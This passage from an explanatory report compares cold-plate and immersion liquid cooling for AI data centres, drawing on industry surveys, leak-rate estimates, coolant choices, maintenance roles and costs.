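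In its 2025 survey, Uptime also asked 861 people to name up to two main barriers to liquid cooling. The most common answers were a lack of standards (39%), cost (38%) and reliability (35%). Maintenance problems and a limited choice of equipment were each named by 26%, and staff training by 16%. These answers cover cold plates as well as immersion, so they can't show that maintenance alone has held immersion back.

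People who already use liquid cooling had similar worries. Among 86 users surveyed in 2024, the most common were cost (41%) and reliability (38%), while about 30% named maintenance.

Suppliers also run surveys. Castrol, which sells cooling fluids for both methods, surveyed 600 industry leaders in 2025, according to the petroleum industry journal JPT. Suppliers know how their products work and can describe service procedures in detail, but they have a reason to publicise successful installations, and their brochures seldom include failure counts or repair times. A large operator's repair records for both systems, with the same servers, would be much better evidence than another opinion survey.

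### Why cold plates became the standard

Cold plates also bring maintenance problems because their hose connections can leak, and water can short-circuit a server. Each server has at least two connections, plus two more where the hoses meet the rack's supply pipes. Davis calls a leak "almost inevitable" in a large installation. At four connections per server, the one-gigawatt example would have 288,000. Even if each leaked only once in 1,000 years on average, technicians would have to deal with about 290 leaks a year.

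The coolant also needs maintenance, because metal parts can corrode and particles or bacteria can clog the narrow channels in the plates. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) reports that operators are settling on a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol. Purified water carries heat better but picks up metal ions and other contaminants more easily. Maintenance staff already know the mixture from other cooling systems, and its consistency across suppliers makes up for its slightly poorer performance.

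Operators also have to agree on who maintains which part of the cooling loop. At large sites, building staff usually maintain the pumps and heat exchangers, and the IT team maintains the hoses and plates inside the racks. These sites often have one or two spare pumping units, so staff can service a unit without stopping the servers.

IDTechEx's *Two-Phase Liquid Cooling* prices each cold-plate system at $200–400, including hoses and connectors. With one for every GPU, this hardware would add $115–230 million to the cost of the one-gigawatt example, or $28–55 million a year when annualised with Epoch's factor for servers. Two-phase fluid alone would cost about $35 million a year, so neither system is clearly cheaper on these items.

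Cold plates still fit more easily into an existing data centre than tanks do. They go into standard racks, and one rack can hold both air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers, so a company can start small. Respondents to Uptime's 2025 survey most often judged whether a liquid-cooling system was viable by how easily it could go into an existing site. Cold plates also need much less coolant than tanks, so the worst possible spill is smaller.

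Cold plates had an early advantage because manufacturers already knew how to use them in mainframes and supercomputers. They could adapt the method for AI training, which uses similar dense racks of powerful chips. Server makers now sell complete racks with cold plates, and many suppliers make the parts. Cosimo Pecchioli co-leads cooling work at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs. He told Sahota that immersion could be made to work, but that "we know cold plates work", and he doesn't expect companies to scrap their investments in cold plates within five years.

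Hotter chips may eventually need more cooling than water cold plates can provide. Uptime Institute's *Investments back two-phase cooling as water cold plate successor* (2026) forecasts that AI racks will soon pass 200 kW. Two-phase cold plates boil a fluid inside the plate, so they can remove more heat while keeping the rest of the server dry. Many of the fluids are also PFAS, but the plates need less fluid than an immersion tank, and a technician can replace a server without opening a tank shared with other servers.
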